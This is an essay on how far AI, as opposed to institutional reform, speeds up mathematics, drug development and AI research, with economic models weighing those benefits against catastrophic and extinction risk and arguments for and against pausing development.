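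In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge conjectured that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment the focusing is much milder than the worst case. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved this local smoothing conjecture in two dimensions in 2019. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension, and the next day OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The proof's main new idea was an auxiliary differential equation, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026).

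The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture that a set containing a needle pointing in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if the set has zero volume. Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case in 2025.

The unit distance conjecture dates from 1946, when Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and proposed a limit. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed that limit. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and had not aimed it at this one or trained it specially for mathematics.

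In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. This took about 10,000 AI agents and "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

More money would probably not have brought these results much sooner. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, including Navier–Stokes. By the start of 2026 only Grigori Perelman had solved one, and he turned the money down. Some of the best analysts in the world had already worked on the Kakeya conjecture for decades.

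Large collaborations are a more interesting alternative. In 2009 Timothy Gowers invited anyone to help find a new proof of a known theorem by commenting on a blog, a method called Polymath. About 40 people took part, and within seven weeks they had found the core of the proof. A later Polymath project built on Yitang Zhang's proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. It cut that bound to 4,680, then to 246 with the help of a new method from James Maynard. A 2010 Polymath project on a famous open problem of Erdős's got stuck, but Terence Tao solved the problem in 2015 by building on a step the group had worked out.

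Polymath worked best when somebody had already found an initial approach that many people could improve. The local smoothing proof, however, needed a new idea at the start. Human mathematicians were making progress and might well have proved the conjecture eventually, but extending the result from two dimensions to all dimensions could easily have taken them decades. The proof is one of the clearest examples in science of what AI itself adds.

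### Thousands of neglected problems

Many people have tried and failed to solve the famous open problems. The case for AI is different for problems that stay open because hardly anybody tries to solve them.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI says it completely solved 63% of the 372, or about 234. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole effort cost $0.4 million to $4 million, not counting the development of the model.

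If a young mathematician costs $100,000 a year, even $4 million would pay for only 40 years of work, or about two and a half working days on each of the 4,000 problems. A year on each would cost $400 million, more than the US National Science Foundation spends on mathematics in a year. A programme of that size is conceivable and would probably solve many of the more obscure problems. It would also train thousands of mathematicians, a benefit we would miss if we looked only at the AI's lower price.

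However, the list also included 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as most important, and Leech and colleagues think at least three of the results are worthy of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. In March 2026, Tao had discussed with OpenAI's Mark Chen how AI could help with the many less prominent problems while frontier research still depended on human judgment (summarized in OpenAI 2026), but seven months later AI was solving prominent problems too.

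Some of these problems may have needed little more than someone to put them to a model. After OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, other models that were already available solved at least one of them. Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that often the only barrier is asking the right question, which probably goes a little too far, because knowing that a problem has a solution is a large hint. Still, listing 4,000 problems and trying them all is a way of organizing research, though it became worthwhile only once an attempt cost less than a plane ticket.

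### What the mathematicians contributed

The amount of human guidance varied a lot. In December 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of number theory predictions from the 1980s. Radar Digital reported that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents. Only a second run without him could show how much his guidance mattered. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI's October release included the prompts for only ten of its proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much help the model had with the rest.

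Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been doing research closely related to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from them. OpenAI says it started on 1 September after hearing rumours that two other prize problems had been solved. If Buckmaster and Alpöge were close to a solution, OpenAI may have brought the result forward by only weeks or months. That would not show that people could have solved the problem without AI, since Anthropic has strong models of its own.

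All the models also learned from work that mathematicians had published. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* complains that one of OpenAI's papers closely resembles a 2016 preprint that it doesn't cite. As with AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank, progress required both decades of shared human work and a model that could use it.

Mathematicians also want to understand a proof, beyond knowing that it has been checked. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes a proof that spends pages on routine preparation and then introduces its crucial step without explanation. The Lean version did not help Yuen understand it. OpenAI seems to recognize the problem. After its models refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some computing problems are, it asked three experts to lead the work of checking and explaining the result. Two of them had helped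 propose the hypothesis. Extra funding for people who check and explain proofs could now be more valuable than it was before AI.

### Could AI compress a century of biology?

Unlike a mathematical proof, which can be checked on a computer, a new drug has to be tested in people. The best-known case for AI in medicine is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He predicted that powerful AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would otherwise achieve in 50 to 100. This AI would do everything a biologist does, including choosing experiments and directing the people or robots that run them.

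Amodei argues that a few broad discoveries, such as gene editing and cheap DNA sequencing, drive most progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often years after they became possible. For example, scientists noticed the bacterial sequences behind CRISPR in 1987 but did not develop the gene-editing tool until 2012. He thinks millions of AI researchers could make such discoveries sooner. Because experiments and trials take time, he predicts a tenfold acceleration rather than a thousandfold one.

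The history of CRISPR also supports reform. Francisco Mojica worked out that CRISPR sequences help bacteria resist viruses, but several journals rejected his paper, and it took more than a year to appear. Even without AI, better editors could have saved some of the 25 years, though probably not most of them.

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, disagrees with Amodei about what is scarce. Her *AI vs Cancer* examines where AI helps cancer research and what funders and policymakers need to change. The Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* identifies the main obstacles as the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky said there are already more scientists than laboratories can support, and that medical knowledge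 has grown enormously while the number of new treatments has stayed flat.

The last claim is doubtful, because the US Food and Drug Administration approved about 24 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 50 a year from 2018 to 2024. A better version of the argument uses costs. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Knowledge and computing power grew quickly over those decades, so something else must have been holding drug development back.

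Javorsky also compares the $540 billion or more that companies are investing in AI in 2026 with the US National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget. But investors would not have given the AI money to cancer research if there were no AI. The comparison is more relevant to public money, which a government could spend on laboratories or trials instead. For example, Roytburg (2025) reports on a billion-dollar partnership in which the US Department of Energy will build two AI supercomputers, partly for cancer research.

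In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University apply the bottleneck argument to science as a whole, comparing AI to extra lanes on a road where a tollbooth causes the jam. They note that the number of papers doubles about every 12 years, yet by many measures progress has not sped up. AI that helps people write more papers could do harm if reviewers can't keep up or whole fields crowd into questions that suit the tool. Their argument is strongest against AI that only drafts papers or analyses data, whereas the AI in Amodei's essay would also work on the bottlenecks.

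OpenAI (2026) lists other bottlenecks, such as reading huge literatures, turning ideas into code and deciding which experiments are most promising. These are real, and AI clearly helps with them. Amodei and Javorsky disagree about how far better thinking can replace experiments. Javorsky accepts that AI is good at predicting whether a compound is toxic, because chemists have large libraries of compounds with known effects. For much of cancer biology no such library exists, and someone would have to pay for the measurements to build one.

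### Faster trials without AI

The RECOVERY trial in Britain showed how much a change in trial design can achieve. It enrolled its first patient with COVID-19 on 19 March 2020, nine days after Peter Horby, Martin Landray and colleagues drafted the protocol. By the end of June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid from the 1950s, saved lives, and that hydroxychloroquine and one combination of HIV drugs did not. Among patients on ventilators, dexamethasone reduced deaths within 28 days from 41% to 29%.

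The organizers got this speed by simplifying the trial. Doctors at 176 hospitals filled in short online forms, National Health Service records supplied much of the follow-up, and several drugs shared one control group. Other trials had access to the same patients, drugs and computers, but most were too small. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock found in 2021 that only about 5% of treatment groups in COVID-19 trials worldwide were in randomized trials large enough to give a clear answer.

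RECOVERY took place in unusually favourable conditions. Patients were plentiful, the drugs already existed, and 28 days were enough to see the result. A trial of a drug for early prostate cancer may need ten years even with short forms. RECOVERY also had a single national health service and officials who asked hospitals to take part, and the United States could not easily copy either.

COVID-19 vaccines are another example. Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days after scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and American regulators authorized the vaccine in December. Those eleven months would normally have been several years, but companies overlapped the phases of testing, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Instant design would have saved only two days. But the design was quick only because researchers had spent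 years on similar viruses and the underlying technology, and AI might have shortened that earlier research.

### A hypothetical drug

The table shows an invented timeline, in years, for a drug that succeeds. AI cuts the discovery stage from four years to one. The reform speeds up contracts and ethical approval, lets trials share control groups, and has regulators review data as it arrives.

| Stage | Today | AI in discovery | Trial reform | Both |
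|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding a target and designing the drug** | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Laboratory and animal safety tests** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Trials in people, including gaps between them** | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| **Regulator's review** | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **13** | **10** | **9.5** | **6.5** |

AI makes discovery four times as fast but the whole process only 1.3 times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law:

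S = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Here S is the overall speed-up, f is the share of the original time spent on the stage that gets faster, and s is the speed-up of that stage. With f at 4/13, even instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.44 times as fast. The trial reform raises f to 4/9.5, and the same AI, which saves three years with or without the reform, then makes the process 1.46 times as fast. The years saved by the two changes add up, but each change makes a larger percentage difference once the other is in place.

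A tenfold acceleration would cut the whole process to 1.3 years. That is impossible here without changing the trials, so Amodei's prediction depends on AI affecting them too, which it could do in two ways.

First, a more effective drug needs a smaller trial. The number of patients required falls with the square of the effect size. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need about 785 patients, but for an effect of 0.4 they need only 196. Amodei makes this point when he says trials are slow partly because most drugs don't work very well.

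Second, about 90% of drugs that enter trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same trials would produce twice as many drugs, although each would still take 13 years. This gain may be the largest AI has to offer, though a timeline of successful drugs leaves it out. But if AI only produces more candidates of the same quality, they will wait longer for patients and investigators.

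### AI-designed drugs and new rules for trials

Early results on the success rates of AI-developed drugs are mixed. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results of drugs from companies that specialize in AI. In phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, compared with roughly half for the industry. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same as usual. Chemists know far more about which molecules are toxic than about what causes most diseases, so this difference fits Javorsky's point that AI does best where there are plenty of data. Ten drugs are too few to show whether AI changes the phase 2 success rate, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

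Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease, is a better test because Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 with a placebo. Only 18 patients received that dose. Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate drug and nearly four more years to get this trial's first results, and larger trials still have to follow.

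In March 2026, a Fortune headline reported that drugmaker Eli Lilly's chief executive found AI "not particularly good" at solving problems in biology or chemistry, though models have improved since then. Also that month, Annette Bakker and Andrew Lo argued in Fortune that drugs that companies have shelved could save millions of patients. These drugs have already been discovered without the need for AI, though it might help pick the promising ones. Testing them requires someone with the money and the legal right to do so.

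Governments have begun to change the rules for trials. In 2025 Britain set a target of cutting the time to set up a commercial trial from about 250 days to 150. That would save more than three months per trial, or most of a year for a drug that goes through three trials in turn. Britain's medicines regulator announced that approvals had become about twice as fast, and credited both reforms and AI tools. The regulator can't say how much each contributed, because there was no period in which it used only one of them.

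### What is speeding up AI research?

AI companies use their own models to build the next ones, and here too, people disagree about what causes the progress. Anthropic let a small team from METR study its internal data and interview about 15 of its staff between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

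The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before it included the latest unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

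METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress had doubled, for example, it would be only 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, doesn't explain the acceleration. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

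Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In METR's early trial, programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had saved them about 20% of their time. In a METR survey of May 2026, people put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, and METR gave reasons to suspect that even this was too high. The amount of code written is also a misleading measure. METR calculated in July 2026 that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, producing eight times as much code makes the researcher only about 2.8 times as productive (8^0.5 = 2.83).

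Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the doubling in the pace of progress to estimate how much more productive AI has made researchers. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and only methods speed up, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Better methods require both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra concludes that AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the 12 times that staff report informally.

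Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic would hardly have left its computing power for experiments unchanged. When AI makes ideas and code cheap, it pays to run more experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress in methods = (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

AI would have to multiply research labour by 7.4 to make methods improve three times as fast without more R&D compute. If Anthropic increased R&D compute in proportion to labour, tripling labour would be enough, and the table shows this case.

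| Progress in methods | Old R&D compute | Three times the R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| **With AI** | 1.83 | 3.00 |

Tadepalli uses the exponents to split the credit, giving 55% to AI and 45% to compute. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to R&D compute, with 20% left over. AI's share is larger if extra computing power is hard to get, because Anthropic would then have added less. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but not compute for experiments.

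The two figures are less contradictory than they look. If Anthropic added the computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the extra computing power nor the faster researchers, and AI's net contribution in the table is the whole rise of 2.00. If Anthropic would have bought the chips anyway, the net contribution is 3.00 − 1.64 = 1.36. Tadepalli's split is more useful to a regulator who wants to know what a limit on R&D compute would do.

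By contrast, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research from start to finish, although AI was automating parts of it. Decrypt reported that month that Google DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The model itself scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and investment in the organization.

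DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reports that six weeks later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different explanation for Gemini's recovery, crediting recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. The two statements may refer to different months or use the term differently. Companies also have reasons to understate acceleration in a safety report and overstate it in an interview.

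| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| **Who assessed it** | METR, with access to internal data | Google itself |
| **Pace of progress** | About twice the earlier rate | Steady, with one model above trend |
| **Main evidence** | Benchmark index, compute and staffing data, interviews | Capability index, human role in code changes |
| **Explanation** | Mostly AI, perhaps 80% | Compute and organization; later also AI |
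| **Main weakness** | Key evidence redacted | No outside check of the explanation |

The difference between the companies could be real, since they have different models and ways of working, or it could come from the indexes. Epoch AI, a research group, found an earlier acceleration in AI capabilities around the time reasoning models appeared. Companies changed several things within a few months, including how they trained the models and how much computing power the models used to answer, so Epoch AI could not isolate the cause.

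The cause of faster progress matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for progress twice as fast as before, but only if the cause is plausibly AI and not extra compute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for faster progress, while Cotra concluded from METR's findings that it had probably already done so. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

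Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate computing power. Figures on R&D compute from before and after October 2025 would test Tadepalli's main assumption. Anthropic could learn more from an experiment, which it could run because it already decides how much computing power each project gets. If it randomly assigned research teams to receive more computing power, its newest model, both or neither, it could fill in all four cells of the table within a few months.

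## Weighing AI's benefits against its risks

Many people who think AI could cause disasters still defend its rapid development because they expect very large benefits. If better institutions could provide some of those benefits without AI, then AI itself adds less benefit to weigh against the risk. How much less depends on how likely such reforms are and on which decision about AI is under consideration.

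### The argument from reform

The argument has four premises:

1. Only benefits that people could not get more safely can justify a risk.
2. Institutional reform could provide a share s of AI's promised benefit B.
3. The reform would go ahead and work with probability p.
4. Reform carries less risk than AI.

The benefit that counts against AI's risk is then only

B(1 − ps)

Suppose B is 10 and s is 0.6, so reform could provide 6 of the 10 units. If the reform is certain, only 4 units count in AI's favour. If its probability p is 0.3, reform provides 1.8 units on average, so 8.2 count.

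Suppose AI also brings a probability q of a loss L, measured in the same units as B. AI is worth the risk on average if qL is less than B(1 − ps), so the highest acceptable value of q is B(1 − ps)/L.

| | Benefit that counts | Highest acceptable probability of a loss of 100 | Highest acceptable probability of a loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reform ignored** | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| **Reform has a 30% chance** | 8.2 | 8.2% | 0.82% |
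| **Reform is certain** | 4 | 4% | 0.4% |

Somebody should accept the risk in every row if they put the probability of the smaller loss at 1%, and reject it in every row if they put it at 30%. The argument can change the decision only for people whose estimates fall in between. If reform is unlikely, it can do so only for estimates between 8.2% and 10%, a range far narrower than the disagreement about AI's risks.

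The formula makes strong assumptions. AI has to provide all 10 units whether or not the reform happens, which makes the two strong substitutes, with an interaction of −6. The reform has to be free, harmless and as quick as AI, and AI must not affect the probability of reform. The formula also treats a gamble as no worse than a certain result with the same average, which is hard to accept if the loss is human extinction. It also assumes that people keep AI's benefit even if the loss occurs. If the loss destroyed the benefit too, the 8.2% would fall to 7.5%.

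### Testing the premises

The first premise resembles the medical rule in the Nuremberg Code of 1947 that researchers may experiment on people only for useful results they could not get in other ways. Taken strictly, though, the premise means that only 4 units count whatever the value of p, because people *could* get the other 6 from reform even if they never will. That standard is fair for a government that could carry out the reform itself, but not for a patient who has no say in it.

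Reform, the safer route, may also be slower. If AI could start now and a reform that was sure to happen could start only in five years, the reform would provide its share for 15 of the next 20 years, and 5.5 units would count in AI's favour instead of 4. Sometimes reform is quicker, as when slowing traffic would take less time than introducing driverless cars.

No single value of s fits all of AI's benefits. For simple tax returns it is probably close to 1, because the tax authority could fill them in. For the proof of the local smoothing conjecture it is close to 0, at least for the next few decades. It is therefore better to apply the formula to each benefit separately and add up the results. Suppose two benefits are worth 5 units each. One reform could replace all of the first but has only a 10% chance of happening, and another could replace a fifth of the second and has a 90% chance.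 Calculating each benefit separately leaves 8.6 units in AI's favour, whereas using the average s and the average p would leave only 7.

Reform may also raise AI's value instead of replacing AI. AI's expected net contribution is the average of what AI adds with the reform and without it, weighted by the probability of each case. In the next table, AI alone always gives 10 and reform alone always gives 6.

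| AI and reform together give | AI's contribution if p = 0.3 | AI's contribution if reform is certain |
|---|---|---|
| **10 (reform replaces part of AI's benefit)** | 8.2 | 4 |
| **16 (the gains add up)** | 10 | 10 |
| **20 (each raises the value of the other)** | 11.2 | 14 |

In the last row, the prospect of reform is a reason to accept more risk from AI. Drug discovery could belong in this row, since faster trials would help more if AI supplied better drugs to test.

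AI can also change the probability of reform. In the middle row, where the gains add up, AI's contribution rises from 10 to 11.2 if using AI raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.5, and falls to 8.8 if AI relieves the pressure for reform and the probability drops to 0.1. The drug companies that pooled their secret protein structures illustrate the first effect, and General Motors' experience with robots may illustrate the second. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is more common.

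The fourth premise is true of most reforms but not all. If clinics dropped the second reader of mammograms, for example, they would miss some cancers. China reorganized its farms into communes in 1958 without any new technology, and the famine that followed killed tens of millions of people. If the reform in the original example has an expected harm of 1 unit, AI's contribution rises from 4 to 5.

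Most of the reforms compared with AI here are local and reversible. Wales could let its councils return roads to 30 mph, whereas losing control of a very powerful AI might be permanent. But this difference gives little reason to prefer reform to mammogram software, because the software's risks are also small and easy to reverse.

### Three choices that people merge

"Should we accept AI's risks to cure cancer?" can refer to several different decisions. In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, the journalist Jerusalem Demsas (2026) points out that AI leaders who talk about curing cancer have different systems in mind. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind means tools like AlphaFold that speed up drug discovery. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has described a man who used ChatGPT to help arrange a personalized vaccine for his dog. Amodei means models that build better models until one can solve almost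 anything. The first two kinds of system already exist, so their benefits cannot justify the risk of building the third.

Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year. Reform would reduce deaths to 80,000, and adding specialized AI would reduce them to 65,000. A much more powerful general AI would reduce them to 15,000 as soon as it was available.

| Choice, if the reform goes ahead | Deaths per year under each option | Lives the AI in question saves over 20 years |
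|---|---|---|
| **AI or no AI** | 15,000 or 80,000 | 1,300,000 |
| **Powerful general AI or only specialized AI** | 15,000 or 65,000 | 1,000,000 |
| **Powerful general AI now or in two years** | 15,000 or 65,000, for two years only | 100,000 |

The net contribution in the last row is a tenth of that in the row above because a delay only postpones the benefit. Someone considering a delay also needs to know only how much of the risk from AI two more years of work could remove, rather than the total risk that would matter in a choice between AI and no AI. If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the delay saves lives on average if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point.

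Without the reform, 85,000 people a year would still die even with specialized AI, and the same delay would result in 140,000 deaths instead of 100,000. Reform can therefore reduce the number of deaths caused by waiting, even when it cannot replace the AI.

Reforms of this kind are available for cancer and hepatitis C. About a quarter of American adults were behind on recommended cancer screening in 2021, and Demsas lists ways to reach them, including reminder letters, mailed test kits and small payments. Drugs cure about 95% of hepatitis C patients who take them, but roughly two thirds of patients do not get proper treatment. A new drug discovered with AI would face the same obstacle, so better delivery and better discovery are complements here.

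The line between specialized and general AI is not always clear. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture had no special training in mathematics, so a society that stopped at specialized tools would lose some benefits that nobody had planned. Specialized AI can be dangerous too, since a model that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a harmful virus.

### Growth against existential risk

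Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. In the simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by a rate g for each year it runs, and each year also brings a probability δ that everyone dies. The society should keep running AI until

v(c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. In the United States it is about 6, since people value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

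If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the society should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, and the society should run AI for 40 years, accept a 33% risk of extinction and become 55 times as rich. If γ is 2, the value of consumption has an upper limit, and the society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% risk. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the society should never start. Jones says that the values of δ are made up.

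A second version suits the question about reform better because it includes growth without AI. The society decides once whether to adopt AI, and the whole risk occurs immediately. The highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

where U is the total welfare of everyone now and in the future, with later years counting for less. With γ at 2 and Jones's other assumptions, U is proportional to

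7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

where m is the share of people who die each year and g is the growth rate. The first and third rows of the table are from the paper, and the others apply the same formula to a society that does better without AI.

| Without AI | With AI | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| **2% growth, 1% mortality** | 10% growth, 1% mortality | 4.9% |
| **4% growth, 1% mortality** | 10% growth, 1% mortality | 2.4% |
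| **2% growth, 1% mortality** | 10% growth, 0.5% mortality | 29% |
| **2% growth, 0.75% mortality** | 10% growth, 0.5% mortality | 18% |
| **2% growth, 0.5% mortality** | 10% growth, 0.5% mortality | 4.3% |

Doubling growth without AI halves the acceptable risk, but hardly any reform permanently raises growth by two percentage points. A single reform that made everybody 10% richer, with or without AI, would lower the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 4.4%.

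Lower mortality matters much more than higher consumption. Halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in this model, and longer lives do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Even AI that made everybody infinitely rich at once would justify a risk of only 7.1% if it did not extend life. The strongest economic case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on AI reducing mortality in a way that nothing else could. The acceptable risk would fall from 29% to 18% if other means could achieve half of the reduction, and to 4.3% if they could achieve all of it.

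Caring more about the future increases this difference. In a version where AI brings infinite consumption and later generations count for more, the acceptable risk is 3.1% if mortality stays the same and 91% if it halves.

In *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden (2024) added 2% growth without AI to the simplest version of the model. This cut the best time to run AI from 37 years to 15 in one case, and in another it made never running AI the best choice. The effect was modest in most other cases, because steady 2% growth adds little once AI has made people very rich. Houlden also tested a six-month pause that would lower AI's annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause slightly reduced welfare in most cases, but in the best case it raised the value of the future by more than 3%.

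### The case for speed

In the 2023 blog post *The costs of caution*, Cotra and Piper respond to people who want to slow AI down and think they would give up only amusing chatbots. About 150,000 people die every day, and better medicine could in principle prevent nearly all of those deaths. AI that could do everything a biomedical researcher does might give the world the equivalent of hundreds of millions of top researchers, up from tens of thousands. Cures that seemed likely by 2200 could then arrive within years. Javorsky's objection that laboratories and data are scarcer than researchers applies here, but even a much smaller speedup could bring cures forward by decades.

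Institutional reform could shrink the benefit that AI itself adds, but that benefit would remain important. Suppose medicine at its present pace would cure most cancers by 2200 and AI would do it by 2040, which is 160 years sooner. If better funding and faster trials could do the same by 2120, AI itself would save only 80 years, which is still enormous. The post nevertheless concludes in favour of slowing down, because a catastrophe would leave no second chance.

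The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is more willing to hurry. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best human experts. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal, because everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it then raises average life expectancy if the probability x that it kills everybody satisfies

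(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. Jones's thresholds are much lower mainly because they assume 100 extra years of life at most and give less weight to later years.

The argument from reform has almost no force against this calculation. Twenty more years of life without AI would be an extraordinary achievement, but they are only 1.5% of the 1,360 years that AI is supposed to add, and the threshold would fall only to about 96%. They matter much more to the question of when to launch. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay in years is

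t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it. The table shows the best delay if research reduces the risk by 10% a year.

| Average years left without AI | Best delay if the risk today is 20% | Best delay if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
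| **40** | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| **42** | 13 months | 9.8 years |
| **60** | 4 years | 12.7 years |

If death rates fall, people can reasonably wait longer for AI to become safer. Bostrom makes the same point about anti-ageing treatments that do not need superintelligence.

The model probably overstates the harm of a short wait. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, or an average of 40 remaining years, but the actual rate is much lower because most deaths come late in life. The paper's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. At a rate of 1%, which allows for the present population growing older, the best delay in the first row would be nearly nine years instead of eight months.

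Bostrom's more detailed models favour moving quickly until superintelligence is technically possible, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. Safety research should progress fastest during that pause, when researchers can test the real system. Bostrom also warns that a pause could push development into secret or military projects, become permanent, or end in explosive progress if computing power kept growing in the meantime.

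All these models count only people alive today. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that judging the best date overall would mean including other important factors. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the omission reckless, since extinction would also deprive future generations of their lives. He adds that few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of humanity.

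### The case for restraint

People who want to slow AI down mostly agree that its benefits could be enormous. In *Is it time for a pause?*, Piper (2023) wanted development to slow immediately and to stop before anyone built a model that could make humans obsolete. On this view, society can still have the benefits later if it waits, but may never have them if it loses control of AI.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Eli Lifland, 2026) sets out the position of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The group wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. It wants to prevent anyone from building AI that could destroy humanity until researchers know with high confidence how to do so safely, which it expects to take many years. If the negotiations failed and China were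 determined to race, the group thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

The group also estimates the effects of smaller measures. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since its other research continues. A rule that made companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would postpone AI able to do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares such measures to slowing a car slightly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

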